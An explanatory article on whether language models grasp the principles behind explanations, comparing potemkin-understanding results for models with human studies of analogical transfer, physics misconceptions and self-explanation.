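# Do language models grasp the principles behind what is explained to them? Tests of understanding, compared with people

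## What it takes to understand an explanation

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers can change the weights by training the model further on new material, which is called fine-tuning, but ordinary use does not change them. Users can give a model new material by putting it in the context, the text the model receives with a request. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

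Language models are good at explaining things, but sceptics argue that they may not understand the explanations. This complaint has two forms, which need different tests. The first is that a model can give a good explanation and then fail to use it. For example, it may define a term correctly but misapply it in the next answer, a failure that some researchers call potemkin understanding. The second is that a model given an explanation, such as a manual or a set of rules, can repeat it and answer questions about it, but cannot find the reason behind the rules or apply them to a case the text doesn't mention.

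When a person explains something well, we usually take it as a sign that they understand it. Ananya's article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an early reason to doubt that inference for machines. When researchers asked GPT-4 and other models of its time questions about text that models had generated, the models often answered incorrectly. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox, because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

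A more recent paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), quantifies the first form of the complaint. It asks explicit questions about stories (what does this character believe?) and applied ones (what will the character do next?). The gap is the accuracy on explicit questions minus the accuracy on applied ones. A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so the paper also reports the two accuracies. Even a large gap must be interpreted with care, because predicting what someone will do takes common sense and causal knowledge as well as knowledge of their beliefs.

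### Five things to do with an explanation

A person who has understood an explanation can usually restate it, apply it to a similar case (near transfer) and apply it to a case that looks different (far transfer). They can also state the principle, which is the general rule or reason they can use to work out new cases, and connect it with other things they know. They may not manage all of this, since people often fail at the harder items in experiments on transfer.

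In an invented signalling system, a harbour keeper sends messages across a bay with a row of four lamps, each lit or dark, and then sets a fifth. The instruction sheet explains that the keeper should light the fifth lamp only if an odd number of the first four are lit. The total number of lit lamps is then always even. If the watcher on the far side counts an odd number, a lamp has gone out, and the watcher should ask for the message again. Someone who has read the sheet might answer five questions about the system as follows.

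| Question | Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fifth lamp for? | "It keeps the number of lit lamps even, so an odd number warns the watcher that one has gone out." | Correct restatement. |
| Another station uses six lamps, and three are lit. How should the keeper set the seventh? | "Lit." | Correct near transfer. |
| A clerk calls the digits 3, 8, 2 and 4 down a speaking-tube, and the listener may mishear one. Which fifth digit should the clerk add as a check? | "They add up to 17, which is odd, so add 1." | Wrong. If the listener hears 6 for 8, the total drops from 18 to 16 and is still even. Adding 3 makes 20, and any single misheard digit then gives a total that is not a multiple of ten. |
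| Why does the lamp code work, in general terms? | "Because the total has to be even." | Repeats the rule. The principle is to choose the last sign so that every correct message meets a condition that any single error breaks. |
| What does your knowledge of storms tell you about the code? | "Storms put lamps out, so the code is useful in storms." | Misses the connection. One gust can take two lit lamps together, which leaves the total even, so the code is weakest on the nights when the keeper most needs it. |

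An examiner who stopped after two questions would give this person full marks. The third answer shows that they mistook evenness for the purpose of the code. Evenness matters only because a lamp has two states. A digit has ten, so a code for digits needs a different check.

The five abilities are not strictly ordered. Someone may get the digits right by instinct but be unable to say why. Someone else may recite the principle from a textbook, but it is then another explanation they may not be able to use. Stating the principle is much stronger evidence of understanding when the same person also handles new cases.

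### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has defended a similar view of understanding why something is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out the six abilities she listed in 2009. If *p* is the fact and *q* is the reason for it, a person who understands why *p* is so must be able to follow someone else's explanation of *p*, explain *p* in their own words, draw the conclusion *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the explanation when told *p*. They must also be able to draw the conclusion *p′* from *q′*, and give *q′* as the explanation of *p′*, where *p′* and *q′* are the fact and reason in a changed case. In the harbour, *p* is that an odd count reveals a lost lamp, and *q* is that the keeper always makes the count even. For the speaking-tube, *p′* is that a total other than a multiple of ten reveals a misheard digit, and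 *q′* is that the clerk always makes the total a multiple of ten. The person in the table cannot get from one pair to the other. On the plainest reading of Hills, that person does not understand why the code works, although she allows that the abilities come in degrees.

Hills's list includes restating an explanation and applying it, but does not distinguish between near and far transfer. The requirement to connect an explanation with other knowledge belongs to work on understanding a whole subject. Wayne Riggs, for example, requires a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together and what role each plays in the larger scheme.

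Other philosophers object that abilities are not what distinguishes understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Emily Sullivan points out that plain knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a person must be someone who would have noticed if it were green. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being that never draws an inference and yet, intuitively, understands everything. Neither objection weakens the list much as a test. Sullivan's argument allows that understanding involves abilities, and Kelp's being never tries to draw an inference, whereas the person in the table tries and gets it wrong.

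Philosophers also disagree about whether telling people things can give them understanding, which bears on the second form of the complaint. Myles Burnyeat held that telling passes on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. A teacher who understands diabetes can explain it to a class without the class coming to understand it. Hills's explanation is that understanding is a skill, and nobody acquires a skill just by hearing about it. Stephen Grimm disagrees. If I ask why you are late and you answer "traffic", I understand at once, because I already have the concepts that the answer needs. On Grimm's view, what a reader gets from an explanation depends on what the reader already understands, and this should hold for a language model as much as for a student. People also misjudge their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we know how a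 helicopter gains lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when we are badly wrong.

### What goes on inside a model

Hills's abilities show up in answers, but researchers can also examine the computations that produce those answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding. The lowest, conceptual understanding, ties many descriptions of a thing to one internal representation. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The second level links such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. For example, a small model that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello maintained a record of the board. The highest level is principled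 understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces a store of memorised cases.

Their main example of the top level is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorized its training sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network's internal workings and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle, a method that works for every pair of numbers.

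So a network can find a principle, but this one needed thousands of passes that changed its weights, whereas an explanation in the context leaves the weights unchanged. Beckmann and Queloz borrow two terms from psychology for this difference. Crystallized understanding is what training has already fixed in a model, while fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle on the spot. Their evidence is mainly for the crystallized kind. For the fluid kind, they cite grid puzzles and note that models typically found them harder than people did.

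They also describe a model as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run side by side with little central control. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the content is, could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises classed apples as institutions than an equally valid one that classed them as fruit. This suggests that the first form of the complaint could arise when a model has the right procedure but another mechanism determines its answer.

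*Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a user's impression of language models. The author imagines a map of the world cut into many small pictures and thrown into a bag. The author claims that a clever person would assemble the pictures into one map, while a model could chain together three or four of them to answer a question but would never look at the whole and suspect that the continents had drifted. The author's evidence is that models writing mathematical proofs tended to define a symbol one way and later use it as though it meant something else. It looks as though the models were stitching chunks together without a single mental model to copy from.

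The author concedes that models assemble ever bigger consistent chunks as they grow, and that perhaps large enough ones end up working as human minds do. The author replies that people notice and repair inconsistencies as they go, without needing a larger brain, but is "not that confident" even of that. Readers' comments questioned the human side of the comparison. One commenter had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their own rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another observed that millions of people must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift, though a third remembered thinking of it as a child. The post contains no experiment, and its remark about proofs describes the models of 2025. Its point about repairing one's knowledge along the way has held up better. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits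 current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but still lists persistent learning during use among the things they lack.

### Why the tests use unfamiliar material

The lamp code would make a poor test for a language model. It is a parity check, a standard technique in computing, and a model whose training data included it could answer all five questions from memory. Published tests have the same weakness, because developers gather training text from the web, where many of the tests and their answers are posted. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known tests.

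Shortcuts are a separate problem, and they work even on questions that a model has never seen. In one test of common sense that Ananya describes, a tree crashes through a roof, the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the model must say what "it" refers to. Text about repairing roofs is far more common than text about repairing trees, so a model can find the answer from word statistics alone. When researchers garbled such sentences until a person could not have answered them, the model RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

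For these reasons many experiments use out-of-distribution material, which is unlike anything the model trained on. Some change a familiar rule. For example, they ask for 27 + 62 in base 9, where each column carries at nine, so the answer is 100 rather than the 89 of ordinary arithmetic. Others build a novel framework, a system of rules or concepts so new or rare that a model can know it only from what the test supplies. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) did this with invented languages, which proved difficult for models that had scored well on established tests of reasoning and language. The paper's preferred explanation is that at least some of the established tests do not measure the abilities they are named for. Real novelty is hard to guarantee, though, because developers seldom disclose their training data and new wording can cover an old structure, as in the lamps example.

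### Competence and performance

Unfamiliar material also adds work, so a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the principle under test. Psychologists and linguists have long separated competence from performance to deal with this problem. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms to fit machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student who knows the material may perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily recognise that language models can perform well without competence, but almost never consider that they may be competent and still perform badly.

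A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. To test its grasp of grammar, one can ask which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results because the first also requires the model to judge sentences when asked. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern in analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar. Models scored lower when the method demanded more besides the ability being tested, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A reasoning model can also fail a problem when its intermediate work is limited to a short length, but solve it when allowed more.

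Comparisons with people go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment on deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' context, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people were given. A human baseline, the score of people on the same task, is therefore usable only if people and models are tested under comparable conditions.

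A single success or failure therefore does not settle whether a capacity is present, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Used carelessly, the distinction could excuse any failure, because some side demand can always be blamed. An examiner can check for this by keeping the knowledge under test fixed, varying how the question is asked, and seeing whether the score changes. For example, the examiner could give the person in the table a calculator for the clerk's digits. If the answer is still 1, arithmetic was not the obstacle.

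## How well people draw principles from explanations

Psychologists and physics teachers tested how people use explanations long before language models existed. Their experiments cover most of the abilities in the lamp example and provide the human baseline that many studies of models lack. They also show that people need a lot of help to apply an explanation to a new case.

### The fortress and the tumour

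The best-known experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour that cannot be operated on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour simultaneously from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

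In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), students read a story before trying the puzzle. A general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and small groups would not. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together. The same principle solves the puzzle, since a large force that cannot take one route can be split into small forces that take several routes and arrive together. Applying this principle to the tumour is far transfer, because armies and rays have little in common on the surface.

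Most students could apply the story to the doctor's problem when the experimenters told them to use it. In the first experiment, all ten students who read about the divided army suggested converging rays, though three needed a reminder to go back to the story. None of the ten students who read no story suggested converging rays. In a larger experiment without reminders, 76% of the students who read the story found the solution, compared with 8% of those who did not. When the story had a similar setting and solution but the general's problem was less like the doctor's, 49% found it.

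Readers can copy the pattern of an example without checking whether it fits the new case. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read this version proposed cutting a path to the tumour or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, although the puzzle rules out operations. Of the other 30 students, 13 did so.

Gick and Holyoak also tested whether people would use the story without being told to. Twenty-seven people memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried to solve the tumour puzzle. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three (20%) solved it, and Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally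 well, recalling about 33 of its 43 statements, and everyone remembered that the roads ran out from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel. The people who got no hint therefore remembered the story and were capable of using it, but most of them didn't think to.

The groups were small, and the result depends on the conditions. When people memorised only the fortress story, 41% solved the puzzle without a hint. Holyoak and Koh (1987) reviewed this line of work in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* and reported that typically about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both. They added that even the 30% may overstate people's ability, because anyone who reads a story and then immediately gets a puzzle may guess that the two are related. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective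 memory* and again found that people with a hint did significantly better.

People apply a principle much more easily to a problem that resembles the one explained to them. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour puzzle and its solution. Three to seven days after the class discussion, the students tried a new problem in a laboratory, with no mention of the course. In this problem, the filament of an expensive lightbulb has broken inside the sealed glass, and a laser strong enough to mend it would shatter the glass. Of these students, 81% thought of using converging lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not cover the puzzle. Holyoak and Koh thought the most likely reason for the difference from the earlier studies was that a laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does.

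### Stating the principle and comparing examples

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people would apply the principle in the fortress story if a sentence added to the story stated it in general terms. In other experiments they asked people to summarise the story or gave them a diagram of the principle. None of these methods helped much when people had read only one story. Most people who read the stated principle still failed to apply it to the doctor's problem, though its wording fully covered that problem.

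Comparing two stories worked better. In the second story, neighbours with small buckets cannot put out a burning shed until a fire chief has them stand in a circle and throw all their water at once. People who described how the two stories were alike were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle, and those who described the shared idea best were the most likely to solve it. When people had two stories, stating the principle as well raised the share who solved the puzzle before any hint from 40% to 62%.

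Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing the stories from the effect of just reading two. They also tested how long the benefit lasts. In the two delayed conditions below, people spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire after reading the stories, and some didn't see the puzzle until a week later.

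| What people read and did | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant story and one unrelated story, no comparison | 25% | 30% |
| Two relevant stories, no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, compared, then a 30-minute delay | 11% | 71% |
| Two relevant stories, compared, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |

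One in ten students would solve the puzzle without reading a story, and only those who compared two stories and then started the puzzle immediately did clearly better. The advantage disappeared when students did half an hour of other work between the stories and the puzzle, but 71% of that group solved it once they had a hint, so they still had the knowledge. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got people to transfer the solution unprompted after a week, but they had to use three stories, ask detailed questions that directed attention to the shared idea, and reword the puzzle to make the common feature easier to see.

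At least one study has repeated the 1983 test of stating the principle, and FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* lists the repeat as successful. A student ran it online with 175 people. Before getting a hint, 39% of those who read the principle along with the two stories solved the puzzle, compared with 14% of those who read the stories alone. Both groups did worse than the college students of 1983. The repeat comes from a set of 176 replications from a graduate course, which Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) compiled in *Eleven years of student replication projects*. Only 49% of those replications succeeded.

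Studies using tasks other than this puzzle also show that comparing cases helps people learn. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled the research and found an average benefit of half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile. The benefit was larger when learners looked for similarities, when they were told the principle after comparing, and when they were tested immediately.

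### Physics students who can calculate

A laboratory puzzle takes a few minutes, so it might underestimate what people gain from months of teaching. Physics courses provide a test of this. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test on force and motion that requires no calculation. Its wrong answers are beliefs that people commonly hold before they study physics. One question is about a collision between a large truck and a small car. Many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force, although they can usually recite Newton's third law, which implies that the two forces are equal.

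When Eric Mazur gave the test to his physics class at Harvard, one student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or according to the way she thought about such things. Practice at textbook problems does not remove the difficulty. In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) tested 27 students in Korea who had each solved, on average, about 1,500 physics problems. The students had little trouble with the formulas and mathematics, but they still held many of the familiar misconceptions. The number of problems they had solved had little to do with how well they understood the concepts. The first form of the complaint about language models also applies to these students.

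Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the inventory or an earlier version of it before and after the course. Because classes started at different levels, Hake compared them by normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

*g* = (average score after − average score before) / (100 − average score before)

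A class that goes from 40% to 55%, for example, has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so *g* is 0.25. The 14 courses that relied on conventional lectures and exercises averaged 0.23, and none reached 0.3. The other 48 courses used "interactive engagement", in which students work on conceptual questions and get immediate feedback from each other or the teacher. They averaged 0.48, although seven fell below 0.3.

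These were not randomised trials, and Hake acknowledged that teachers with high gains were more likely to volunteer their results. *Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics* (2016) examined two decades of published scores and also found that interactive courses were more likely to produce large gains, among both well-prepared and poorly prepared students. Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014) pooled 225 studies in science, engineering and mathematics, and found that active learning raised scores on examinations and concept tests by 0.47 standard deviations. But even in Hake's interactive courses, the average class achieved less than half of the possible improvement, so many students finished a whole course without grasping the principles it was meant to teach.

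### Explaining to oneself

Some learners get much more than others from the same explanation. In *Self-explanations*, Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. The more successful half later solved 82% of the test problems and the less successful half 46%. The successful students spent much more of their study time working out why each step followed and relating it to the principles in the text. They were also quicker to notice when they did not understand something, while the weaker students tended to say that they understood.

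This could simply mean that able students talk more, so Chi and colleagues (1994) ran an experiment, reported in *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*. They had 14 eighth-graders explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and 22 among those who reread. Explaining took longer than reading the text twice, so the extra time may account for some of the difference.

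Reviewers have disagreed about how reliably self-explanation helps. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) described the evidence that it helps people recall a relevant example as inconsistent, and considered comparison the best-established aid to that kind of transfer. Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, pooled 69 results on learning more generally and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations from prompting people to explain. Both assessments can be right, since a person may learn a text better and still fail to think of it when facing a different problem.

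Trying to explain something can also show people how little they understand it. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The same people then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped, and dropped further when a question exposed a gap in their understanding, such as how to pick a lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, and did not appear for procedures such as baking or for the plots of films.

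Later researchers extended the finding to politics and claimed that people who try to explain a policy also become more moderate about it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) tested this in three preregistered replications with a total of about a thousand people. Trying to explain a policy lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, consistent with the original finding, but it left their opinions as extreme as before.

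### Conditions for a fair comparison

If untrained people often miss a principle, a model that also misses it may be no worse than they are, but the comparison is fair only if both had similar help. A model that receives a rulebook and a task in one request is like the students who had the fortress story in front of them and were told to use it. Its results should be compared with those students' 76% success rate, not with the 20% who succeeded without a hint. The 20% figure is the right comparison when the principle appeared in a model's training data and nothing in the question suggests that it applies.

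The standard that people set for models also depends on whether they are experts in the subject being tested. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) asked why people seldom connect distant subjects in laboratory studies, though such connections are common in the history of science. They gave people everyday events and asked for analogies. When a principle important in geoscience could explain the event, expert geoscientists often thought of a geological case that worked in the same way, even without being asked for a causal analogy. People from outside the field were more likely to produce such analogies when asked for causal ones. The geoscientists lost their advantage when the principle behind the event came from outside their subject.

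A fair test would give people and models the same examples and instructions, and would let either both or neither consult the material. Equal time is harder to define for a model, but researchers can report how long people had and how much intermediate text the model could write. They should also say who the people were. The study that introduced the term "potemkin understanding" has no human baseline, and published human scores on grid puzzles depend on whether they describe the average participant or a whole panel.

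Models and people also have to be marked the same way. In the 1980 experiments, people could list as many solutions as they liked, and converging rays counted even if the person later rejected the idea. The 76% also includes incomplete answers, such as sending rays from several directions without making them weak. Only 57% gave the full solution. A test that allows a model one attempt and requires a complete answer is harder than the one those students took.

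## Defining a concept without being able to use it

Language models can fail much as the physics students did with Newton's third law. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it used words that did not rhyme, and when they asked about the result, it seemed to recognise the mistake. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In their view, no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers.

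### Why exams work for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

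Their framework puts this in mathematical terms. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each text in *X* the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can hold, whether correct or mistaken. A keystone is a set *S* of texts from *X*, with none to spare, for which the following is true:

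If *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

So a person who gets everything in the keystone right must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *c* on the whole keystone but differs from *c* on other texts. Each of those texts is called a potemkin.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways, and an examiner has three poems with different numbers of syllables per line.

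| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Mistaken person: "5, 8 and 5 syllables" | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Mistaken person: "any three short lines" | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Model | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |

Among people, only someone with the correct interpretation rejects the 5-8-5 poem, so that poem alone is a keystone. The model also rejects it and would therefore pass the exam. But it accepts the 4-4-4 poem, and this mistake is the potemkin.

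A keystone designed for people is therefore a valid test for models if models can misinterpret the concept only in the ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues state the condition as *H* being equal to the corresponding set for models, but it would be enough for *H* to contain every interpretation that a model can have.

### The experiment and its numbers

The researchers used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as haiku and slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked the definitions themselves and judged 211 of the 224 (94.2%) correct.

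The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a piece about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In editing, they changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

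The 0.55 does not mean that models got 55% of the classification questions wrong. Guessing would give 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a guesser score 1:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Dividing by two gives an error rate of 27.5%, so the models classified 72.5% of the examples correctly. The other two rates need no conversion, because the researchers doubled only the one for classification. Halving them would wrongly suggest that models failed only 20% of the generation and editing tasks. The breakdown by subject confirms that these rates were not doubled. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a rate of exactly 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, with a standard error of zero, as expected if they failed every time. A doubled 50% would have a standard error above zero.

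The complaint that the study inflates its numbers is fair for classification but not for generation or editing. The study doubles the classification error rate because an error rate of 27.5% is much worse on a question with two possible answers than on one with many. But the doubling makes classification look like the hardest of the three tasks, when models made the fewest errors on it.

The evidence behind the averages is also unevenly spread. Of the 791 edits that the researchers marked, 630 were in game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject. For generation, each model wrote only one example per concept. Some of the requests were also hard for reasons other than the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off. A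 person who understands the idea might well need several attempts. Another condition required a symmetric game in which no number appears twice in the combined payoffs of both players. Read literally, this is impossible, because players who choose the same strategy in a symmetric game get the same payoff. This condition could affect at most one of the nine game-theory requests that each model received.

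For the psychological biases, models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and their majority view became the correct answer. Models disagreed with that view in 31% to 41% of cases, but failed only 0% to 27% of the time when they had to write their own examples of biases. Some of the classification errors may therefore be disagreements about borderline posts.

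### Would people do better?

Nobody gave these tasks to people, so the experiment cannot show that the failures are unique to models. The plain-language summary in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the failed tasks as simpler than exam questions and easy for anyone who truly understands the concept. That may be true of recognising a haiku, but it is doubtful for the payoff tables.

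The larger difficulty is whether defining a concept is a keystone, meaning a test that people pass only if they understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues write that they "have faith" that people who can define a haiku clearly have understood haikus. This is plausible because the definition of a haiku is close to a set of instructions. It is less plausible for concepts that are easy to memorise and hard to apply, such as Newton's third law, which people can state without understanding. The formal argument is valid, but it applies only to concepts with a real keystone, and the experiment assumes that the definition is one for all 32 concepts.

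The researchers anticipated part of this objection and tried longer keystones. In a simulation, a model had to define a concept and also answer several classification questions correctly before they tested it on ten more. This improved the results only modestly. If models fully understood some concepts and not others, a few correct answers should have identified the ones they understood, so the errors seem to be spread across concepts. However, the standard was strict, because a model had to get all ten questions right. A model that answers each question correctly 72.5% of the time, independently of the others, would do this only 4% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy only 60% of the time.

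They also considered whether people would find the tasks too hard and concluded that they would not. Their evidence is a set of examples chosen to show mistakes that people would not normally make. These examples show that some failures look strange, but they don't measure how often people would fail the same tasks.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A model might fail because its idea of a concept is consistent but mistaken, or because it has conflicting ideas of the concept. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate request, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether it was an example. The incoherence score is the share of answers that conflict with what the model had tried to write, again doubled so that guessing scores 1.

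The overall score was 0.22, which means a conflict in 11% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in about 30% of cases, and on game theory Claude did so slightly more often than chance. Reasoning models were far more consistent, with conflicts in 1.5% of cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

This test needs no outside marker and no assumption about people, but a model that is consistently wrong or writes only obvious examples gets a perfect score. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it misclassified 23.5% of the examples the researchers supplied, so incoherence does not explain much of its potemkin rate. The framework also treats an interpretation as a function with one fixed answer for each text, which is hard to reconcile with a highly incoherent model.

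The researchers then extended self-marking to other subjects. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If it answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error. The same model then marks both versions in separate requests. It should accept the original and reject the altered one, and the researchers count each failure to do so as a potemkin. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling.

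The table gives all these results as plain error rates.

| Model | Classification errors | Generation failures | Editing failures | Conflicts over its own examples | Unexpected marks for its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
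| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| o1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it marked, if the answer was right. Other misunderstandings go uncounted because the model accepts a wrong answer.

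The weak step in the argument is the assumption that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. In the paper's own illustration, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's paternal great-grandfather and the other's maternal great-grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people are third cousins, then rejected that answer when marking. The answer is correct, because the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins and the next generation are third cousins. Claude's marking was wrong, but a person who knows what a cousin is can also miscount the generations.

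Other disagreements may come from the procedure. Nobody systematically checked that the model's new questions were clear, and an ambiguous question can have two defensible answers. The marking instructions require an answer to be completely correct, including its reasoning, so a model may reject a sound answer because of a minor fault. A model may also fail to insert a real error when asked to. It is then right to accept the altered answer, but the procedure still records a potemkin.

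Even if every disagreement did reveal a misunderstanding, the lower bound on the rate of misunderstanding would be 31%. Doubling that figure compares it with guessing, but doesn't show that another 31% of the answers involved misunderstandings. The last two columns of the table also rank the models differently. The reasoning models have some of the lowest rates of conflict over their own examples but only middling results when they mark their own answers. The two procedures evidently measure different things, and neither directly measures how well a model understands a concept.

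All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and potemkin rates do not seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) studies a related skill by having models define a concept, look for a counterexample, and then repair the definition. In six runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus both wrote the definitions and looked for the counterexamples. Some concepts produced far more valid counterexamples than others, and the pattern was similar in all six runs. Repeated repairs did not steadily improve the definitions. Nearly every definition of "to forgive" kept the idea of giving up resentment, but the content of definitions for some other concepts changed from one repair to the next.

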